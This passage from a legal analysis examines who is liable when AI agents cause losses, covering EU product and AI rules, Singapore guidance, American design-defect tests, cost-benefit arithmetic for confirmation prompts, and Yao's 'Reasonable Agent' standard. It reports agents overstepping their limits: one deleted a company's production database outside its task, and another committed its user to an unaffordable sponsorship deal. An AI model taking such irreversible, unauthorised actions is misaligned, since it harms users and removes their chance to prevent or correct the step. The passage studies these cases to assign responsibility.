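The shop can't remove this right in its terms of sale. The official comments to section 10 suggest a confirmation screen, though the law doesn't require one. A shop that leaves it out bears the risk of its customers' mistakes.

The rule covers an individual's errors in dealing with someone else's software, so it does not normally cover a mistake by the user's own agent. Heyneman made no such error, because his agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman, who may have had no idea what Heyneman wanted. If a user's agent mistakenly orders 100 items from a shop's automated checkout, the user hasn't made the error either, and the ordinary law of mistake applies.

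When a deployer operates the agent, a user could try a broader reading of section 10. The deployer is "another person", so a badly worded instruction might be an error made in dealing with its electronic agent. But section 10 undoes the electronic record that the other party received, which here is the user's instruction to the deployer. Cancelling that instruction would not cancel a sponsorship deal with somebody in Davos. A vague instruction also may not be an error, since the user may have typed exactly what they intended.

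Legislators could adapt the idea by making a deployer bear the loss if its agent took an irreversible step without giving the user a chance to prevent or correct it. They would need to decide what happens to outsiders who relied on the transaction, and whether a user who gave a clear instruction in advance has already had that chance.

The EU has a firmer rule for online shops. Its e-commerce directive of 2000 requires businesses that take consumers' orders through a website to give them a way to find and correct input errors before ordering. That duty, too, protects people dealing with a seller's system, and was not written for someone instructing an assistant.

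### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. This settles for the EU a question that American courts find difficult. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't cover the agents that caused the losses in Davos and at PocketOS. Each member state has to put the directive into its national law.

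A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant shows is likely. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

The directive also covers destroyed or corrupted data, but only individuals can claim, and only for data they don't use for professional purposes. A parent could bring a claim if an agent told to "clear out the old pictures" permanently deleted the family photographs. The limits exclude PocketOS, as well as someone who lost an inbox they used partly for work. Data that the owner can restore from a backup at no cost doesn't automatically count as a loss. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial harm, so it would not have helped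 Heyneman with his sponsorship bill.

For the parent, the main issue would be whether people are entitled to expect an agent to ask for confirmation before it permanently deletes something. The designer's publicity would matter, because advertising an assistant that anyone can leave in charge of a computer encourages people to expect a good deal of safety.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding a decision or stopping the system. Most email and coding agents aren't high-risk under the Act. An agent that could dismiss employees would be, because the Act lists decisions about ending employment as a high-risk use.

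Being able to stop a system is also different from requiring it to ask first, and a stop button would have come too late for PocketOS. The Act does require prior approval in one area, remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have verified it. European lawmakers therefore know how to write such a requirement, but chose not to write a general one.

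Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety rules.

### Official guidance on approval

Singapore's government has come closest to recommending this design. IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, advises organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. Its examples include irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. Organisations should also consider requiring approval for unusual actions, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work, and may let users set their own limits on purchases.

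The framework also warns about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system too much when it has worked well before, so an approval button alone may not be enough to follow its advice. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, but a claimant could still use it as evidence, much like the developers' own guidelines, at least against a company that does business in Singapore.

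IMDA's later discussion paper on liability makes no specific policy recommendations. Most of the lawyers in its working group thought that contract and negligence law could handle many cases with some adaptation. But they expected claimants, especially consumers, to have serious practical difficulty finding out what had gone wrong and which company was responsible.

### Which designer should owe the duty?

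The group also said that responsibility is hard to divide because the model developer, who can do most to shape an agent's underlying behaviour, knows little about how people will use it. Businesses closer to the user know more about the task but have less power to change the model.

Herbosch argues on economic grounds that developers should bear most of the responsibility, because they choose the training data and safeguards and can spread the cost of safety across all their customers through the price. A single improvement in how a model handles vague instructions would reach every product built on it. English law may develop in a similar direction. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, issued a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According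 to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

On the other hand, Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the taskforce doesn't expect developers of general-purpose models to usually be liable for downstream harm they couldn't foresee. The developer of a "system" may also be the harness maker, who decides how much the model can do alone. A model developer can't see whether a particular folder has a backup, and a deployer may have told the model never to ask. But the model developer can foresee that some agents will delete things on a guess, so it should at least train its models not to do this and warn its customers.

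The strongest reason to give the harness maker the main duty is that its software can stop an action even when the model has misinterpreted or lost an instruction. But the software may not detect the danger. A harness that checks only for well-known destructive commands would have let the PocketOS deletion through, unless it also held back every request it couldn't identify.

A deployer knows things the other two don't, such as which database is live and how much the agent may spend. It also usually has the contract with the user. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, suggests that courts may ask whether a company took reasonable care in choosing, testing and monitoring an agent and in keeping people involved. Those demands are reasonable for a bank, but a shop with three employees can't test a language model properly or negotiate with its developer, so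 it will have to rely on the product's default settings.

Herbosch argues that users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make informed decisions about the technology. The same principle would suit deployers. A harness maker would have to supply a working confirmation, backup or block for irreversible steps and turn it on by default. A deployer that understood the risk and turned the safeguard off would then take on most of the responsibility for what followed. The harness maker would keep more of the responsibility if it had hidden the risk or made the setting confusing.

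Yao suggests testing such a division against the facts by looking at control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and departure from the assigned task. In the PocketOS case, the agent departed from its task and nobody had authorised the deletion. Cursor controlled the harness, Anthropic trained the model, and Crane relied on guardrails that Cursor had advertised. Railway designed no part of the agent, but it controlled the deletion itself and could have delayed it. A court could reasonably find more than one of them at fault.

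The claimant's chance of being paid then depends on how the law divides liability. Under the EU directive, a harness maker is liable for the whole product and a model developer can be liable for a defective component. When both are liable, the claimant may collect the full amount from either. In many American states, each defendant pays only its own share, at least for some kinds of loss. If a jury assigns 60% of the fault to a deployer that has gone bankrupt, the claimant may recover only 40% of the damages.

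IMDA's working group left open who should pay when every company took proper precautions and the agent still did something nobody expected. Strict liability would spare victims a long argument about fault, but the group feared that this liability could become open-ended and make some people less careful. A designer whose agent permanently deletes files based on a guess would have trouble calling that unexpected, because developers and regulators have been warning about it since at least 2025.

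## How could an agent that asks show that another design was defective?

A user whose agent has deleted the wrong files may argue that a better agent would have asked first. In a product liability claim, the court would compare the agent that caused the loss with a safer one that the designer could have offered. It would make that comparison only if it treats the agent as a product and the economic loss rule doesn't block the claim.

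### The test for a defective design

The best-known American version of the test is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a collection of teaching materials, reproduces the section. A design is defective under this section if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and if leaving out that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". It is enough that either the seller or an earlier business in the supply chain could have adopted the alternative. A deployer could therefore be liable for an agent with no confirmation step, even if only the harness maker could have added one.

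The phrase "not reasonably safe" leaves designers some freedom. According to the notes to New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), the state's model jury instructions, several designs of the same product can be reasonably safe. An agent that archives mail without asking may be as acceptable as one that asks before deleting it, so a claimant can't win just by describing a slightly better product.

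Courts usually decide whether a product is reasonably safe by weighing its risks against its usefulness and cost, which lawyers call the risk-utility test. New York courts use seven factors, which Chief Judge DiFiore listed in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019):

- the product's usefulness to the public and to the individual user
- how likely it is to cause injury
- whether a safer design is available
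- whether the maker could make it safer while keeping it functional and reasonably priced
- whether the claimant could have avoided the injury by using it carefully
- how aware of the danger the claimant should have been
- whether the maker can spread the cost of a safer design.

Most of these factors would favor someone who lost mail to an agent working overnight. A sleeping user can't supervise each step, and a software company can spread the cost of a safeguard over thousands of subscriptions. Published warnings about agents would help the designer argue that the user was aware of the risk. The main dispute would probably be about usefulness, because people buy agents to avoid doing the work themselves.

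### What ordinary users expect

Some states use the older consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) found that fifteen states and the District of Columbia required both a risk-utility analysis and an alternative design. Seven states kept the classic consumer expectations test, and most of the others combined the two tests or let claimants choose between them. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) likewise reports that few courts have adopted the strict alternative-design requirement, although most use some form of risk-utility test. The difference may matter less in practice, since a survey that Clune cites found that claimants nearly always offered an alternative design even in states that didn't require one.

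California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, allows either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), a claimant can show that a product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Putting that burden on the maker would help a claimant against an AI company, because the company has most of the data.

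California's Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (Baxter, 1994). Claimants can't rely on it when jurors would need expert help to know how safe the product should have been. When everyday knowledge is enough, however, the maker can't defend itself with expert evidence about risks and benefits, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a model jury instruction. A claimant would therefore want to argue that everyday knowledge is enough. Jurors may well have a view on whether an email assistant should permanently empty an inbox without asking, but they are less likely to have one on how a coding agent should handle a login key that gives access to a hosting company's storage.

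Expectations may also change as people read about agents that delete things. In *Barker*, Tobriner refused to let the public's low opinion of a dangerous product reduce the maker's responsibility for it. A California harness maker therefore couldn't defend its design by arguing that everyone knows agents are unreliable. That argument might work in a state that uses only the classic test.

### What the claimant has to prove

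New Jersey's instructions have a blank for the feature that the claimant says was missing, and a claimant should be able to fill it in with a precise design rather than "the agent should have been more careful." For PocketOS, the alternative might be a harness that holds any request that could delete data from an outside service, shows the user which data would be affected and what depends on it, and sends the request only after the user approves. The description should include what happens if nobody replies, because a harness that went ahead after ten minutes would not have protected Heyneman while he slept.

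The alternative must also have been feasible when the designer sold the product. This is easy to show for a confirmation step, which harnesses have offered for years, and harder for a model that reliably notices missing information. Choosing the date may be difficult because companies update agents often. The most sensible date is probably the release of the version that caused the damage, since the company could have included the safeguard then. New Jersey jurors must assume that the maker knew about the danger, and the state's courts hold makers to the standard of an expert in their field. A harness maker there would fail if it argued that its staff had never thought about stray login keys.

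Next, jurors weigh the alternative's safety benefits against its disadvantages, including lost usefulness and any new dangers. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, likewise counts human oversight as part of the burden in the Hand formula. Under the New Jersey instructions, the alternative must make the product safer overall, not just prevent the claimant's own injury. An agent that asked about every file might have saved this claimant's accounts, but it would also have got other users into the habit of approving requests without reading them.

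The claimant must then prove causation by showing that the harness would have noticed the risky step and that this user would have read the question and answered it correctly. Heyneman could probably prove this because he couldn't afford the sponsorship. Crane's case would depend on the question's wording. He would surely have rejected a request to delete PocketOS's production database, but he might have approved one that showed only a storage volume's ID number. The harness's records could help if the user had carefully rejected similar requests before.

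In cases about missing warnings, some American courts presume that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the maker shows otherwise, which makes causation easier to prove. A court could extend this presumption to questions an agent failed to ask. A designer would try to rebut it with the 13.6% refusal rate from Anthropic's experiment.

### Counting the cost across all users

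The rule for when to ask deals with one question at a time, but a design affects everyone who uses the product. Suppose an agent handles 1,000,000 tasks a month and never asks questions. A claimant proposes a version that asks before a permanent deletion whenever several files or folders fit the instruction, which would happen in 20,000 of those tasks. The existing agent misreads 2% of the 20,000, or 400, and each mistake costs $500 on average, so the mistakes cost $200,000 a month.

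If asking questions prevents 70% of a $200,000 monthly loss, it saves users $140,000 a month. Each question takes $2 worth of the user's time, which adds up to $40,000 a month. The agent that asks therefore leaves users $100,000 a month better off before the cost of building it, so it should pass a risk-utility test unless it is very expensive to build.

Now suppose the proposed agent asks a question in all 600,000 tasks where the instruction is at all vague, and the extra questions prevent no further losses. The questions would cost $1.2 million a month and still save only $140,000, so the design fails.

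| Proposed design | Questions a month | Loss prevented | Cost of questions | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before ambiguous deletions | 20,000 | $140,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 gain |
| Asks about every vague instruction | 600,000 | $140,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,060,000 loss |
| Asks before ambiguous deletions, but users catch only 13.6% of mistakes | 20,000 | $27,200 | $40,000 | $12,800 loss |

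The claimant's alternative design therefore has to include the trigger, the rule for when the agent asks. If the benefit stays the same, the design stops being worthwhile at 70,000 questions a month.

The trigger must also cover the claimant's own accident. If only one folder fitted the instruction, and the agent deleted it although the user had meant something else, the narrow trigger would not have made the agent ask. The claimant could extend the trigger to all permanent deletions, but an extra 100,000 questions would cost another $200,000 a month. The claimant would then have to show that the extra questions prevented enough additional losses to justify that cost.

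The result also depends heavily on what share of mistakes users catch. The narrow version breaks even at 20%. Occasional, specific questions probably work better than the routine permission requests in Anthropic's experiment, but a claimant would need evidence of this, ideally from a trial with real users.

If questions would prevent between 20% and 50% of the losses, a user might be able to prove a defect but not causation. At 30%, for example, questions would prevent $60,000 in losses and cost $40,000, so leaving them out could be a design defect. But a typical user would probably have missed the question, and couldn't prove causation from the average alone. The maker could then sell a defective design and rarely have to pay damages, unless courts awarded them for the lost chance of preventing the mistake.

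A designer may already have a cheaper safeguard. Suppose the agent keeps deleted files for 30 days, which prevents 90% of the losses. Adding questions would then prevent 70% of the remaining $20,000 in losses, or $14,000, but would still cost $40,000, so a claimant couldn't reasonably insist on the questions.

Courts don't have to treat the arithmetic as decisive. Under New Jersey's longer risk-utility instruction, a product isn't reasonably safe unless the maker has reduced its risks as far as possible while keeping it useful. A claimant could use that wording to argue that the agent should have asked the narrow questions even if they cost slightly more than they saved. A court may also give extra weight to losses to people who never chose to use the agent.

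### The Reasonable Agent standard

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which relies less on calculation. An agent meets it if its software enforces certain norms that people follow when they plan and act together. Yao takes these norms from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who studied how people on a shared project fit their plans together and respond to each other. Yao claims that users often rely on AI agents as if the agents shared plans with them, not that the agents really do.

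The standard has four requirements:

- Constraint verification gates: the agent must describe a high-risk action and get the user's approval before taking it. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects other people, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
- Epistemic transparency: when the agent gives advice that someone might rely on for an important decision, the interface must show how certain it is and where the information came from.
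- Runtime grounding: during a long job, the software must check periodically that the agent is still pursuing the user's goals. It could do this by making permissions expire or by limiting the number of tool calls.
- Forensic logging: the company that controls the records must keep tamper-evident copies of the instructions, actions and approvals. If records are missing, a court may hold that against the company.

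Yao wants approval steps for technical operations, like those in coding tools, and also at points that matter legally, such as a promise to pay money.

After an accident, a court would examine the specific step that caused the harm and use the records to answer four questions:

1. Did a person give the agent a goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step in an ordinary way?
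3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take an irreversible or otherwise high-risk step without confirmation?

If the agent pursued the user's goal by unauthorised means, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. A client usually isn't responsible for how a contractor does the work, so liability would fall mainly on the developer or deployer that gave the agent too much freedom. If the agent substituted its own goal, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job for private business, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect. The answer to the fourth question decides whether the agent needed confirmation, but not which comparison applies.

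The Davos sponsorship was an unauthorised way to pursue an authorised goal. Yao would hold the developer, the tool provider or the deployer liable if the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent full authority to make contracts.

The PocketOS incident, which Yao doesn't discuss, is harder to classify. The deletion was connected to the agent's task, but not in an ordinary way. A court could reasonably choose either comparison, and its choice would determine whether the developer was strictly liable.

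Yao's standard gives the same result as the calculation in the invented example if only the 20,000 ambiguous deletions count as high-risk. But almost every email an agent sends affects someone else, so if 600,000 tasks involved sending email, the standard read literally would require confirmation for all of them, at a cost of $1.2 million a month. Yao does refer to "risk-calibrated" confirmations, and accepts spending caps and previews as other ways to protect the user. The standard is more workable if safeguards only have to be proportionate to the risk, but then the court still has to estimate risks and costs.

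Yao considers it an important advantage that a court can check for these features by examining the code, the interface and the records, without deciding whether a model's output was reasonable. But a simple checklist would also pass a feature that doesn't work, such as a confirmation that 86% of users approve without noticing the danger. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmations and that researchers still need to test the standard.

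### Strict liability or negligence instead?

No court has adopted Yao's standard. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which presents case studies of agent failures, describes the lack of established legal doctrine for such failures as an open challenge. Yao also discusses work by David Vladeck and Phillip Morgan that favours a simpler rule, strict or product liability, over a detailed inquiry into fault.

In the invented example, $60,000 of losses would remain each month even with the narrow questions. Under the alternative-design test, users would normally bear these losses because the maker had taken reasonable precautions. Under pure strict liability, the maker would pay for them and could recover the money by charging an extra six cents a task.

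Strict liability would spare victims the cost of hiring experts to argue about triggers. But some instructions are so badly worded that no reasonable agent could have known what the user meant, and careful users would pay for other people's mistakes. Yao accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of the interaction isn't available. When the developer or deployer controlled the records and failed to keep them, Yao would treat the missing records as evidence of a defect.

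Other scholars think existing negligence law is adequate. According to Yao, Anat Lior argues that courts can treat AI failures as foreseeable in general even if nobody could predict a particular one. Yao agrees that this can help establish a duty of care, but thinks it doesn't explain how to divide fault among the developer, the deployer and the user. Sharkey would choose among them more simply, by holding liable whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For irreversible steps, that would often be the harness maker, because it can add one safeguard for all its customers.

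In practice, negligence and the alternative-design test are similar. Clune notes that the drafters of the Restatement acknowledged moving back towards Learned Hand's negligence formula. Under Barker, a claimant can win without proving that anyone behaved carelessly, which helps if the company's internal discussions are hard to obtain. Either way, a claim about a missing confirmation would involve much the same evidence about costs, losses and users' behaviour.

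### Hindsight and averages

After an agent has deleted a company's accounts, it seems obvious that it should have asked before deleting them. The law deliberately allows some hindsight, since New Jersey jurors must assume that the maker knew such an accident could happen. But the maker could not have known which of a million tasks would go wrong.

A fair comparison should use a trigger for asking that the designer could have written before the accident. Experts could apply it to the previous month's tasks, count the questions the agent would have asked and estimate the losses they would have prevented. They should then leave out the claimant's accident and see whether asking is still worthwhile. If it isn't, the claimant has probably tailored the trigger to a single event.

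Courts will also have to decide whether to judge one output or the agent's behaviour across many cases. A model may ask about an instruction on one run and guess on the next, so one mistake is weak evidence of a bad design. The invented agent's 400 harmful mistakes all came from the 20,000 tasks that involved an ambiguous deletion, a failure rate of 2%. Its maker could instead count all 1,000,000 tasks, most of which involved no such deletion, and report a success rate of 99.96%.

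The second figure is more useful because it covers the tasks that the proposed safeguard would affect. It also fits New Jersey's explanation that risk-utility analysis especially suits products that work well in some circumstances but are unreasonably dangerous in others. The single accident still matters for causation, because the claimant must show that the safeguard would have prevented that loss.

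Even if the agent makes fewer mistakes on average than a human assistant, that doesn't excuse its maker for leaving out a worthwhile precaution. The maker would still have to explain why it didn't use $40,000 of its users' time to save them $140,000.

### Rival agents and later fixes

A claimant may point to a competitor's agent to try to prove that a safer design was feasible. In *Barker*, a construction worker sued after lumber fell from a loader and hit him. His expert testified that the loader should have had outriggers, arms that steady a machine on the ground. The maker's expert replied that no competing loader with a similar lifting height had them, but admitted that a competitor offered them as an option on a loader that could lift to 40 feet, compared with 32 feet for the maker's loader.

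Lawyers would have similar arguments about whether two AI agents are comparable. A coding agent that asks before changing a live database shows that such a question is technically possible, but not that an email agent should ask equally often. The claimant would also have to show that the rival agent's questions reduce harm. When Ji and colleagues ran the same model in two harnesses, asking more often did not reduce harm.

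The designer's own later version may be a better comparison, but Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars it as proof of a defect if it came after the injury. The official notes quote a Victorian judge, Baron Bramwell, who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The more important reason for the rule is that companies might hesitate to fix a danger if the repair could be used against them in court. *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters* (Chao and Santos, 2019) gives another justification, which is that the rule protects juries from hindsight bias.

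Suppose an agent deletes a customer's data in April and the harness maker adds a confirmation step in May. The customer can't use the update to prove that the April version was defective. But if the maker disputes that a confirmation step was feasible, the judge may allow the update as evidence that it was. In a 1961 case about a plane crash, a federal appeals court allowed a later change to a part as evidence of feasibility. The maker can usually keep the update out by conceding feasibility, but then the customer no longer has to prove that point.

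Timing matters for software that changes every week. If the maker released the confirmation on Monday and an older version deleted the data on Tuesday, the federal rule doesn't exclude evidence of the release, because the release came before the harm. A comment on Minnesota's version of the rule, published by the Minnesota Legislature, cites a case that allowed evidence of design changes made after the claimant bought the product but before the accident.

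The rules also vary between courts. California's state courts have allowed evidence of later fixes in strict liability cases since Ault v. International Harvester (1974). In the Texas Rules of Evidence, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* allows a maker's written notice to a purchaser about a defect as evidence of the defect. A harness maker that emails its Texas customers about a faulty deletion safeguard may therefore create evidence against itself, although staying silent could expose it to a failure-to-warn claim.

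Several federal appeals courts have held that Rule 407 doesn't cover changes made by someone who isn't a defendant. If PocketOS sued only Cursor in federal court, for example, Railway's new 48-hour recovery period might be admissible. It would show that delaying deletions was practical for Railway, but not necessarily that Cursor could have done the same.

### Safeguards that customers can decline or switch off

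Many harnesses let customers decide how often the agent needs approval, so a harness maker could argue that it offered a safer design and the customer declined it. The leading New York case on this defence is the Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999). A reversing school bus had hit Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in her employer's bus yard. The manufacturer offered an alarm that sounded whenever a bus reversed, but the employer had decided not to buy it because neighbours were already complaining about noise, and he told his drivers to use the horn instead.

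The court decided for the manufacturer. Under its rule, a product isn't defective for lacking an optional safety feature if three conditions are met:

- The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the feature is available.
- The product has normal uses in which it isn't unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the feature for its own intended use.

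A software company that turns off confirmations for an agent working on disposable test files could easily meet these conditions, because it understands the work and can keep the agent away from live data. Someone who installs an email assistant and clicks "Don't ask me again" probably doesn't meet them, since they may not know the setting also covers permanent deletion.

The Scarangella exception is harder to apply to deployers because they often choose the settings for other people. In Fasolas, a man rented a construction loader without the optional door kit, which cost $800 to $1,000, and died when a small tree came through the open cab. The lower courts held that the exception couldn't apply when a maker sold to a rental company. The Court of Appeals disagreed and ordered a new trial, reasoning that a rental company may know its customers well enough to judge the risk. A deployer that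 offers an agent only to trained accountants might also know its users well enough, but one that offers it to the general public would find the risk harder to judge.

The defence has limits even in New York. Mausler's *New York Court Weakens Product Liability Defenses* discusses a 2009 decision by the same court that may have narrowed it. A maker also has less reason to make a confirmation optional than a door kit, because including it in every copy of the software costs almost nothing. The maker's best reason for offering a choice is that some customers work better without the interruptions.

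That reason deserves some weight. Ausness (2014) argues in *Danger Is My Business* that personal autonomy and consumer choice can sometimes outweigh safety. The New York court also cited the effect on the range of products available to consumers as a factor in design cases. A programmer who keeps good backups should be able to buy an agent that works without stopping.

Yao would accept a user's decision to switch to autonomous mode as a partial defence if the decision was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Such a decision could increase the user's share of the fault or show that the user had accepted the danger. But it would not give the agent unlimited freedom to take steps with legal consequences. In Yao's example, a user who lets an agent send replies on its own has not permitted it to invent damaging accusations about someone else.

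Yao's approach is stricter than Scarangella's, where the employer's choice defeated a claim by a driver who had no say in it. It also suits AI agents better, because a setting chosen for one task can later affect people and data that the user wasn't thinking about. A harness could let the programmer turn off confirmations for a test folder and still require a separate, clearly worded choice before the agent deletes anything from a live database.
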